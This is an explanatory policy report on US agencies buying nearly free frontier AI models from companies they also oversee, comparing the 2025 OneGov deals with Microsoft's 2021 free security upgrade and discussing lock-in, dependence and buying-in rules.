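# Discounted AI for governments and the commercial dependence of those who oversee its developers

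## Governments that both buy from AI developers and oversee them

Several governments now buy artificial intelligence from the same few companies that they test, investigate or regulate. These companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok. In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began offering their models to US federal agencies for a dollar or less per agency, and all four companies now sell to those agencies at a discount. Other public bodies test the same models for dangerous abilities or investigate the companies' conduct.

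A government can investigate AI developers while advertising their products to its own agencies. In October 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents. Six weeks later, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, was still advertising both companies' products on its website. On GSA's *Buy SI*, any federal agency could get Claude at 40 percent off and ChatGPT at half price. The discount applied to tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes.

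The "SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence". President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use this term in place of "AI", but the order gives it the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so it covers the same products. California's governor responded by telling state agencies to keep using "AI".

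### How a US agency buys an AI model

Federal agencies usually buy ordinary commercial software under long-term contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) has signed with many sellers. These contracts set prices and conditions in advance, and agencies place orders under them, often after comparing a few quotes. The largest group of these contracts is the Multiple Award Schedule. In April 2025 GSA added OneGov, a programme through which it negotiates software prices for the whole federal government at once, expecting one very large customer to get a better deal than hundreds of small ones.

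Agencies often buy AI through a reseller, a firm that holds the government contract and passes on the developer's licence. GSA sends agencies to resellers for Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. An agency may therefore use a model every day without its own contract with the company that trained it.

Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that when something goes wrong, the rights of the government and the developer depend on who holds the contract, what kind of contract it is and how the model reaches the user. In one of her military examples, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The agreement was an "other transaction", a type that falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, so the parties have only the protections they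 wrote into it.

Companies that sell cloud services to agencies must also have security authorisation from FedRAMP, the programme that clears such services for federal data, or be in the process of getting it. The agency's own security officials have to approve the system too. These checks protect the data, but they also leave fewer alternatives for an agency that is unhappy with its supplier.

An agency that pays a flat price can add a thousand users at no extra cost, but one that pays by token is charged for every document a civil servant feeds into the model. GSA warns buyers that usage costs "can grow quickly without proper monitoring and management controls", and advises them to start with a small group and set limits. That is sensible advice for a new customer, but it is harder to follow for an agency whose whole staff got used to using the model while use was free.

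### Who oversees the developers

The main US testing centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Press coverage uses both acronyms for the same small office.

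According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's staff sign voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Its mandate doesn't let them demand a model, delay a release or fine a company. CAISSI is also industry's main point of contact in the government, and its mandate includes arguing against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, an unusual duty for a safety tester.

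Although it needs developers' consent, the centre has gained considerable access to their models. By May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. In March 2026 the centre also agreed to help GSA evaluate models for federal buyers, as NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) reports.

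It does all this on $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House.

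A second US tester is the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service. The June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA's director decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, but they can decline because the order rules out any mandatory licence. The White House finalised this testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it,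 with no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

The FTC has legal force, but over a different subject. Its founding statute bans unfair competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC Authority Over AI* (Jung, 2025) lists the agency's powers over AI companies as investigation, enforcement and rulemaking. The FTC has used its investigative power to study the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. A company can't simply refuse an FTC subpoena the way it can refuse a request from CAISI. But the FTC has no general authority to approve a model before release.

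Outside Washington, oversight powers vary. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and the attorney general can sue those that don't. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside a government department, tests models under voluntary agreements and has no power to impose penalties. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the most power over the models themselves. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and run its own evaluations, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

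The roles of buyer and overseer overlap more than this list suggests. Tillipman describes the US approach to military AI as "regulation by contract", in which limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons increasingly come from deals between the government and individual companies, and these deals bind only their signatories. Where that is so, a purchasing office does some of a regulator's work, and its bargaining position becomes a matter of public policy.

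### What cheap AI might do to a public body

Google's promotional price for Gemini, 47 cents per agency until February 2027, is far below the usual one. The concern is what position agencies will be in when the discount ends, since few people would object to the discount itself.

That depends on switching costs, meaning everything a customer must spend or give up to move to another supplier. If a benefits office has tuned its instructions so that Claude drafts letters correctly, the weeks it would need to retest them on Gemini are a switching cost. A customer is locked in when such costs keep it with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Lock-in can be technical, meaning that systems cause it, as when an office's case-management software would need rewriting to work with another developer's model. It can also be behavioural, as when caseworkers have learned the quirks of ChatGPT and ignore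 its replacement out of habit.

Commercial dependence goes further than lock-in, which may only mean paying more than the public body would like. A public body is commercially dependent when it cannot do its work without one or a few particular suppliers, and so cannot refuse their terms. A tax office in this position would have to stop processing returns if it lost its supplier.

Regulatory capture, as distinct from dependence, is the steering of a regulator's decisions toward the interests of the industry it regulates. An example would be an agency dropping a reporting rule because the companies it regulates dislike the rule. Dependence can lead to capture, but so can lobbying and the hope of a later job in the industry, and a regulator that needs a company's product can still rule against the company.

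Critics of the discounts fear four harms. Agencies could be locked into a worse product after a better one appears. A supplier could raise its prices once leaving has become expensive. It could also learn what officials are working on, including any work on the company itself, from usage data such as prompts, outputs, uploaded files, and records of who used the system and when. Finally, it could gain political influence because ministers and agency heads listen more carefully to a firm whose product they need.

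The expected benefit is added capacity within weeks, from a tool that an agency could never have built and might have waited years to budget for. Overseers may gain more than most agencies, since $10 million a year pays for few engineers.

### Three claims about dependence

Arguments about these deals tend to run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

To establish that an agency which merely buys AI comes to depend on its supplier, one would want to know what stops working when the supply stops, how long a replacement takes and what it costs. Counting licences is not enough. For instance, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot for summarising meetings, sorting email and writing first drafts, with between 1 and 100 licences or users for each. This shows that the commission uses Copilot, but its staff could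 presumably do these tasks without it.

The most striking report of dependence concerns the US military, which reportedly kept using Claude in its operations in Iran after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. These are press reports about a secret setting and warrant some caution. If they are right, the dependence was serious but gave Anthropic little leverage, because the government was prepared to keep using Claude without the company's consent. Claude had also reached the classified networks through the defence contractor Palantir, so the episode is poor evidence of how a one-dollar offer affects a civilian office.

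A separate claim is that an overseer depends on a company it oversees. Supporting this claim requires evidence from inside the overseer about which products its staff use, for which tasks, and whether an investigation or a test could go ahead without them. The FTC plans to use more AI, and its chief AI officer wrote in *Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-25-21* (Gray, 2025) that the agency would draw on GSA's expertise to do so. The FTC also publishes an inventory of its AI uses. But a plan to adopt AI doesn't show that FTC lawyers would be unable to build a case against OpenAI without ChatGPT. For the NSA, there is a little evidence against such dependence. When OpenAI amended its Pentagon deal in March 2026, it said the department had affirmed that the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement.

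CAISI and the UK institute need developers' permission to test unreleased models. This gives developers leverage, because one that dislikes its results could give the testers less access. But this dependence is not commercial, since the testers would be in the same position if their governments had never bought a licence.

The hardest claim to test is that a government's general reliance on these companies makes its overseers reluctant to act, even if the overseers use no AI themselves. The pressure would come from leaders who do not want a regulator to upset a supplier that other departments need. Showing this would require finding a decision that was more lenient than the facts warranted, and evidence linking the leniency to the reliance, such as a memo, testimony or a pattern of gentler treatment for suppliers than for other companies.

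One would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that the current US administration dislikes regulating AI anyway. In July 2025 it directed the FTC to review past actions that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025). That was before the first one-dollar offers, so the offers cannot have caused it. In September 2026 the vice president was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). CAISSI's silence is also ambiguous. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could mute its findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it money and attention. Either could happen without anyone in government depending on Claude or ChatGPT.

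The FTC's subpoenas count somewhat against the claim, since they went to two current suppliers. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the investigation one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. But a subpoena is an early step that takes fairly little effort, and an agency can let an investigation fade without announcing it. It is also hard to check whether the US government is tougher on frontier developers it doesn't buy from, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all sell through GSA. Comparisons over time and between governments would probably be more useful.

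## Microsoft's free security upgrades for US agencies after 2021

The AI discounts began in August 2025, so it is too early to see much of what agencies do when they end. An earlier Microsoft offer has already ended. In 2021 the company gave federal agencies a security upgrade free for up to a year, and many began paying for it when the free period ended. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reconstructed the deal in November 2024 with help from eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on it. Most spoke anonymously, and one who gave his name, Karan Sondhi, now works for a competitor that says it lost federal business because of the deal. Their account of Microsoft's motives calls for some caution, but the company confirmed the main terms.

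### From a cyberattack to a free trial

Microsoft sells its office software to government customers in tiers. In 2021 many federal employees had the G3 licence. The G5 licence added advanced security tools, and its retail price was nearly 60 percent higher. Microsoft's salespeople had pushed the upgrade for years with little success, because officials balked at the cost and already had other suppliers for some of the same functions.

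In the SolarWinds breach, discovered in late 2020, Russian state hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal data from several agencies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration and the National Institutes of Health. Agencies on G3 lacked features that might have alerted them to the attack. At a hearing in February 2021, members of Congress accused Microsoft of charging extra for basic security. The company soon offered agencies a one-year free trial of a single tool, Advanced Audit, but fewer agencies signed up than it had hoped.

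The White House wanted more, so Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, for an initiative to announce at a cybersecurity summit that August. The administration thought the advanced tools should come with the licences the government already had. Microsoft would only give them away for a limited time, with free consultants to install them. At the summit, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. Microsoft staff called the package the "White House Offer", and ProPublica values the upgrades and consulting together at hundreds of millions of dollars.

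The consultants were there to avoid a repeat of Advanced Audit. Sondhi explained that customers often don't use free software because installing it and retraining staff is a nuisance. Under one proposal, the consultants would have desks and phones inside the agency and access to its network, and would get the products running and teach employees to use them. In June 2022 a Microsoft representative offered the Department of Veterans Affairs this kind of help for free, writing that the company was "working in conjunction with the White House".

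During the free period, a Microsoft vice president asked his staff to forecast which customers would pay for G5 once it ended. According to former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that had accepted the offer, including all the military branches, moved to a paid G5 licence when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Sondhi said many civilian agencies did the same. ProPublica doesn't give any agency's bill, so the best available guide to the extra cost is the 60 percent gap in retail prices, though large customers may well have negotiated a smaller increase.

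### Why agencies kept the upgrade

Accepting the upgrade was easy because Microsoft's consultants did most of the work. To remove it, an agency would have had to find, buy and install replacements itself and retrain its staff, without leaving a gap in its defences.

Leaving also got harder during the free period. Microsoft's salespeople advised agencies to cancel rival security products, since the G5 bundle made them redundant, and called this the "take-out" strategy. Sondhi estimated that a typical upgrade could displace half a dozen or more suppliers. An agency that followed the advice saved money at first, but going back to G3 would have meant buying the cancelled products again.

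The salespeople also expected the upgrades to increase use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which charges by storage and computing power. Accepting the upgrades could therefore cost an agency more than the new licence fee, and the agency could not look up the extra amount on a price list.

But Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, told ProPublica that agencies had been free to use other suppliers, that Microsoft had no guarantee of renewal, and that customers kept the upgrade because it performed well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products but declined to name them. A presidential order from May 2021 also required agencies to strengthen their defences, so some would probably have bought new security tools anyway.

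The renewals are hard to interpret because customers renew when they are satisfied but also when leaving is too difficult. But the Defense Department had resisted G5 for years because of its price, and every part of the department that tried the upgrade then paid for it. The free period probably changed some of those decisions. It is much less clear how many of these customers would have left if leaving had been easy.

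The upgrades gave agencies better tools for detecting and investigating attacks while foreign hackers were targeting them, without the wait for a purchase to go through. The Defense Department called the upgrade "crucial" to its security goals, but ProPublica reports no estimate of how many attacks it prevented. Relying on one supplier also carries a security risk. In 2023 Chinese hackers exploited Microsoft's lapses to get into the email accounts of senior US officials. Two senators, Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt, later criticised the Pentagon for deepening its dependence on the company. Faehl rejected the idea that customers are at greater risk because they use Microsoft's products.

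### Gifts, competition and a phone call

Federal agencies normally have to buy through competition, and their employees may not accept gifts from companies that want government business. Microsoft gave away the consulting under "gratuitous services" agreements, which allow an agency to accept free work if the donor agrees in writing that it won't be paid. It treated the software as a "100% discount" on existing contracts.

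Several lawyers doubted that this was enough. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the upgrade could count as an illegal gift, though he knew of no earlier case that had applied the gift rule this way. He compared it to a carmaker lending an agency a free fleet for a year in the hope of selling it the cars. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, said the free services let the government bypass competition now and locked it in for future purchases. Christopher Sagers, a professor of antitrust law, thought Microsoft might have engaged in "exclusionary conduct" because it had made its product hard to remove before rivals could bid. Microsoft said it had designed the offer to avoid antitrust problems. ProPublica reports no ruling against the company.

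Microsoft told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust concerns. The review turned out to be a phone call between Smith and Tim Wu, the president's adviser on competition policy. Wu said he told Smith that the White House couldn't approve the deal, because that was a matter for the Justice Department or the FTC. Microsoft then withdrew its statement and described the call as informal. Wu said that Neuberger, who "wanted to get this deal done", had pressed him to speak to Smith.

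This is the closest the case comes to showing that a government's need for a supplier affected oversight. An official who urgently wanted Microsoft's help pressured Wu, a colleague responsible for competition policy. But Wu gave no approval and had no power to enforce antitrust law. The pressure also came before any agency had used the free upgrade, so dependence on the upgrade can't explain it.

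However, the government's reliance on Microsoft evidently didn't stop a federal panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, from criticizing the company. After the 2023 email breach, the board blamed Microsoft for a series of avoidable errors and pressed it to overhaul its security culture. The military had already moved to G5 by then.

Oversight of Microsoft could also weaken because a regulator has too few staff, whether or not it uses the company's products. In a follow-up article in April 2026, ProPublica reported that FedRAMP, the cloud security programme, had serious doubts about the security of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for government. FedRAMP authorised it after five years, partly because it lacked the resources to continue the review. It also relied on outside assessors paid by the cloud companies. GSA, which houses FedRAMP, denies that this creates an inherent conflict of interest.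 FedRAMP now has even fewer staff, and agencies want it to clear AI tools.

### What agencies bought next

In September 2025 Microsoft joined GSA's OneGov programme. GSA (2025) promised up to $3.1 billion in savings in the first year. Agencies could sign up until September 2026, and some discounts last up to 36 months.

GSA's *OneGov IT* lists 70 percent off the upgrade from G3 to G5 and 25 percent off G5 itself. If G5 still costs about 60 percent more than G3, and the larger discount applies to the difference, an agency paying $100 for G3 could upgrade for about $18 extra, rising to $60 once the discount ended. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, was also free for up to 12 months, but only for customers with G5, the licence that many agencies had first tried for free in 2021. The new deal again included workshops to help agencies install and adopt the products.

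One term waives Microsoft's egress fees, the charges for moving data out of its cloud, which should make it easier for agencies to leave. GSA also denies that OneGov causes lock-in, saying that agencies still choose their products and must follow the usual competition rules when they order.

Such competition may have little effect on the software's maker. In April 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs awarded a five-year Microsoft agreement worth up to $4.65 billion to Dell Federal Systems, a reseller. HigherGov's *47QTCA22D003G-36C10B25F0093*, an entry in a contracts database, lists the award as a full and open competition with two bids. But because the order was for a Microsoft agreement, the bidders were presumably competing to resell Microsoft's products.

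By May 2025 the department had committed $466.6 million to this agreement. It planned to spend $985 million on software in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2026), a statement from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The commitment equals nearly half of that amount, though the comparison is rough because the agreement may also cover cloud services. Harris adds that the department wasn't tracking how many of its most widely used licences were in use, so it couldn't tell whether it was buying too many.

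The $4.65 billion agreement should not be attributed to the White House Offer, because ProPublica shows only that Veterans Affairs received the sales pitch, not that it accepted, and the agreement covers far more than a security upgrade. Nor should the Pentagon's five-year Microsoft agreement of May 2026, also through Dell and worth about $9.7 billion. The Department of War's *War Department Signs $9.7B Technology Deal With Dell for Microsoft Services* says the deal will save $422 million a year. The contract notice, as MeriTalk reported, refers to the department's "existing reliance on Microsoft products" and names Windows and Office, which agencies were using long before 2021. Microsoft already had the largest share of large agencies' software payments in the 2021 fiscal year, at 31.3 percent, according to FedScoop's *Software license purchases need better agency tracking, GAO says*, so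 the free upgrades deepened an existing dependence.

Microsoft has kept changing its prices and tiers. In a blog post, *Advancing Microsoft 365 Government* (2025), it announced new list prices for G3 and G5 from July 2026, with any increase above 10 percent spread over several years. It also said it would add stronger email protection to G3, a small step towards what the White House had asked for in 2021. It later announced G7, a new high-end suite that government cloud customers could buy from October 2026 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1*).

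### How far the comparison with AI models holds

ProPublica's April 2026 article treats the White House Offer as a warning about the AI companies' promotional prices. In both cases, a company gave agencies a product for almost nothing and could charge much more once their staff were used to it. But a chatbot is usually much easier to replace than the software in G5.

Much of the difference lies in the identity system, which checks who a caseworker is when she logs in and controls which mailboxes, files and programs she may open. To replace it, an agency has to move every account and permission and reconnect the programs that rely on them, while keeping everyone working. A mistake could lock staff out or let an intruder in. By contrast, someone who uses ChatGPT in a browser to shorten a memo can paste the same memo into Gemini. She may get a worse result or miss her saved instructions, but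 the switch doesn't disrupt the rest of the office.

The AI companies also started from a weaker position than Microsoft, which already supplied the operating system and office programs on most federal employees' computers and used the bundle to push out specialist rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all offered agencies very low prices at around the same time, so an agency could try several models before choosing one. Agencies can still form habits, but having several offers makes it harder for any one company to become the only practical choice.

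The comparison gets stronger as AI moves beyond chatbots, which users can replace by opening another website. In *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025), Microsoft told agencies that its AI was now part of many products they already used. It also offered them AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for case management and contact centres. To switch suppliers, an agency that has connected such agents to its records and trained its staff to work with them would have to rebuild and retest those connections while still answering the public's calls.

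## The one-dollar OneGov agreements of 2025

AI companies began making offers similar to Microsoft's free trial on 6 August 2025, when GSA announced that any federal agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, for one dollar for a year. Anthropic matched the price six days later. Google, xAI and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, then undercut them one after another. By late November, an agency could have bought all five products for $3.14.

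| Company and product | Announced in 2025 | Price per agency | Term | Who could buy | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | 6 August | $1 | One year | Federal agencies | Unlimited use of advanced models for an additional 60 days; training; a user community |
| Anthropic: Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | 12 August | $1 | Up to one year | Executive, legislative and judicial branches | Technical support |
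| Google: Gemini for Government | 21 August | $0.47 | Through 2026 | Federal agencies | Ready-made AI agents; enterprise search; image and video generation |
| xAI: Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | 25 September | $0.42 | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies | Dedicated engineers; training |
| Perplexity: Enterprise Pro for Government | 19 November | $0.25 | 18 months | Federal agencies | A choice of models from several developers |

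Perplexity's product runs models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside its own, so it gave agencies a second route to those companies' models. Perplexity was also the first of the five to sign directly with the government, as GSA (2025) announced. The others sold through resellers.

Like Microsoft in 2021, the companies helped agencies get started. Anthropic promised to help agencies fit Claude into their daily work, and xAI assigned engineers to do the same for Grok. *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* (Khalsa, 2026) reports that Google's offer included free help setting up a secure cloud environment.

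xAI's offer had a paid next step as well. GSA (2025) described an "upgrade path" from the 42-cent product to subscriptions aligned with federal and military security standards, which had more features and higher usage limits. An agency with sensitive data or heavy use would probably have needed the paid version fairly soon.

Anthropic's offer covered more of the bodies that oversee AI companies than the other offers did, because it included Congress and the courts, although GSA made this subject to their approval. Congress writes the laws that AI companies must follow, and federal judges hear lawsuits against them. None of GSA's five announcements excluded the FTC, NIST or other agencies that investigate or test the developers. Overseers could therefore have accepted these offers, but the announcements don't show that any did.

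### What the price covered

The announcements priced the products per agency, while one GSA listing gave a price of one dollar per user. The per-agency price is correct. A GSA spokesperson explained in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that a dollar covered everyone in an agency, whether it had 1,000 users or 5,000. Agencies had previously paid $191 per user per year for the same product, or $191,000 for 1,000 licences. Even a dollar per user would have been a discount of more than 99 percent.

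The definition of an agency is a little less clear. xAI (2025) offered Grok to every "department, agency, or bureau" at 42 cents for 18 months, so a large department might have paid the fee several times, for a total of a few dollars.

The end dates could cause more trouble. GSA (2025) announced that Google's offer was valid through 2026. But *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*, a page from the reseller Carahsoft, advertised the price only until 30 September 2026, and Khalsa described it as the rate for the first 12 months. An agency planning its budget would have had to work out whether the date was a deadline for ordering or the end of the discount.

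### Orders, access and use

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's office of IT products, gave this number at a conference (Government Executive, *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says*, 2026). If all the orders were for the nominal-price products, the government paid about $120 in total.

Smeltzer said the orders had brought "availability" to about 3.4 million people across government. A month earlier, MeriTalk had reported that OneGov had "nearly 3.4 million users" in 70 government organisations. Smeltzer's wording was more careful, because the total presumably includes employees who could log in to a product their agency had ordered but have never opened it.

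OpenAI told FedScoop in August 2026 that it had more than a million users across federal, state and local government (*OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026). This is the nearest thing to a count of actual use, but the 2025 dollar offer was only for federal agencies, so it can account for only some of those users. Google answered FedScoop's questions with links to examples of Gemini's use, and Anthropic didn't reply.

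None of these numbers measures dependence, because a civil servant who uses ChatGPT once a month to shorten an email and an analyst who relies on it throughout the week both count as users.

Smeltzer named the departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State among the buyers. These four are ordinary customers that don't oversee frontier developers, so their orders don't show whether the FTC or CAISI uses the products.

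### The claimed savings

When GSA announced OpenAI's 2026 terms, it said OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion. It attributed about $1.4 billion of this to AI agreements that had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million employees.

That is $400 per employee, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier price of ChatGPT Enterprise. At $191 each, licences for all 3.5 million employees would have cost about $670 million a year, less than half of the claimed saving.

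GSA told Washington Technology that it calculates savings by subtracting the price agencies paid from the commercial list price and multiplying the difference by the quantity they bought (*GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov*, 2026). Where it lacks transaction data, it adds savings that vendors have reported. So the baseline may be the commercial price, which could be well above the $191 that agencies used to pay.

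Commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, or $240 to $420 a year, according to a legal complaint summarised in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025). One licence for each of the 3.5 million employees, priced near the top of this range, would cost about $1.4 billion, so GSA may well have calculated the saving by multiplying a commercial price by the number of employees with access. But it could have reached the total in other ways. Some employees had access to several products, the calculation may cover more than a year, and GSA may have included AI products from other companies. Its explanation gives neither the list prices nor the quantities, so outsiders can't reproduce the number.

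The quantity matters because agencies take more of something when it is nearly free. Suppose a department would have bought 5,000 ChatGPT licences at $191 each, for $955,000, but gives all 50,000 of its staff access under the dollar deal. If GSA counts every employee, even at the old $191 price, the calculated saving is about $9.5 million. The department's budget is better off by less than $1 million, because it would have spent only $955,000 without the deal. The other 45,000 employees may well benefit from ChatGPT, but the list price is a poor measure of how much.

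GSA's spokesperson called the figure "estimated cost avoidance", which is a better description than "savings". Multiplying OpenAI's million users by $191 gives $191 million a year. The comparison is rough because it includes some state and local users and omits everyone who used Claude, Gemini or Grok, but it shows how much the estimate depends on whether one counts only the people who use a tool or everyone who could.

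A Washington Technology columnist doubted GSA's savings figures from the start in *GSA’s OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025). He pointed out that GSA often promised savings of "up to" some amount and that some discounts were open only to certain customers. He had asked GSA for contract numbers so that he could track spending, and had filed a freedom of information request for some of the agreements. GSA had answered neither request when he wrote.

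### The case for nearly free trials

Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, explained the deals by saying that agencies wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". This is reasonable, because an agency that buys thousands of licences at full price has to find the money and justify the choice before its staff know whether the product suits their work. For a dollar, it can try the product first, and if the product is bad, it loses some staff time but very little of its budget.

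The offers also made it cheap to compare rivals. A benefits office could have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini draft the same letter and keep the product that made the fewest mistakes. When GSA added Gemini, it argued that the extra choice would help sustain "a strong and resilient procurement ecosystem". Some organisations probably tried more than one product, since MeriTalk counted 70 organisations across all of OneGov and they placed more than 120 orders for AI. This is weak evidence, though, because the counts are a month apart and an organisation can order the same product twice.

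An approved tool is safer for staff than an unapproved one. Smeltzer said employees could now use AI at work "perhaps without losing your job". FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 percent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation hadn't approved. An agency has little control over what staff paste into a personal account, but it can set rules for a product it has bought.

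But the licence is only part of the cost. In FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, one AI leader said the deals would be a great idea if the companies also paid to connect their tools to an agency's own systems, which they don't. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, replied that an agency would have to pay for that integration even if it bought the licence at full price. She considers a deal good if an agency gets something it needs for less than it was willing to pay. Murphy is right about any single purchase, but a one-dollar price may persuade an agency to start an integration project it would otherwise have rejected, and the agency loses what it spent on that project if it later switches suppliers.

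### Loss leaders

In a March 2026 paper, procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argued that OneGov pricing works as a loss leader, a product that a company sells below cost to win more profitable business later. In a passage quoted by FedScoop, she wrote that a nominal price makes the deal look "exciting and low risk", while the real costs "arrive later".

Tillipman's argument starts with the price. An official who is about to spend $5 million will ask what the product costs in the second year and how the agency could move its work elsewhere. There seems little point in asking when the price is one dollar. Staff then begin to rely on the product. They save their instructions, organise their projects in it and stop doing some tasks the old way, perhaps until nobody remembers how. By the time the supplier quotes a real price, the agency has to weigh it against the disruption of leaving. "The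 leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote.

She is concerned that the deals create behavioural lock-in, though not necessarily technical lock-in to a single product. At a webinar, she used herself as an example and said that if she had to destroy her Claude account and the projects in it, "I would weep." To protect agencies, she proposes that companies commit to a post-promotion price before they join OneGov, and that agencies track how dependent they are becoming.

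Stanton, speaking at the same webinar, argued that the government loses leverage when dozens of agencies negotiate separately, and that OneGov fixes this. They could both be right. A single large buyer has more power before its employees adopt a product and may lose some of it afterward. The buyer should therefore use its early advantage to settle the later price, which on the public record GSA mostly didn't do.

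FedScoop looked for renewal terms a few weeks before the first deals expired. Carahsoft's page for Gemini said that customers "must renew at a per user price" but gave no figure. ChatGPT's renewal price would depend on the number of users, and subscriptions wouldn't renew automatically. Claude's page gave only the date access would end.

Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he didn't expect the price to stay at a dollar. He thought suppliers would analyse each agency's use during the promotion and charge on that basis, showing their costs and what they hoped to gain from the deal. He welcomed this as "fact-based pricing". It would be better than an arbitrary number, but the supplier would also know how much the agency used its product when they negotiated, and might know this better than the agency did.

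Some people inside government assumed that the companies' purpose was lock-in. Mike Horton, who was the Department of Transportation's acting chief AI officer until November 2025, told FedScoop that the companies wanted him to build workflows on their products so that he would be stuck when the price went from a dollar a year to "a million dollars a minute". FedScoop had earlier reported, citing unnamed sources, that the low prices seemed intended to speed up adoption and get officials to approve tools more quickly. Speeding up adoption was also GSA's stated aim.

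Horton's old department shows how a discount can lead to a long commitment. It signed a five-year, $89 million contract for Google Workspace, a set of office programs that Google had discounted by 71 percent under OneGov. Executives at Google and Carahsoft said the OneGov savings had made the contract possible. But the department may simply have preferred Google's product at that price, so the contract doesn't show that a 47-cent trial of Gemini led to the purchase.

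The companies have not published what the offers cost them or what they expected to earn later, so the loss-leader argument rests mainly on the prices and on how such offers usually work. The argument is still strong, because it is hard to think of another commercial reason to sell an entire department a year of ChatGPT for a dollar. The companies might also have wanted good publicity and good relations with the White House, but they could want those and future sales too. How much the government loses depends on what agencies pay afterwards, and the discounted prices that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2026 were far below Horton's million dollars a minute.

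### The rule on buying-in

The *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), defines buying-in as an offer below anticipated costs from a company that expects to recover the loss later. The company may expect to do this by increasing the contract amount after winning, for example through overpriced changes to the work, or through follow-on contracts "at artificially high prices".

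Section 3.501 of the regulation doesn't forbid such offers but treats them as a risk, because they may reduce competition or lead to poor work. Its one firm requirement is that the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, "must take appropriate action" to stop the company from recovering its loss through the price of contract changes or of follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis".

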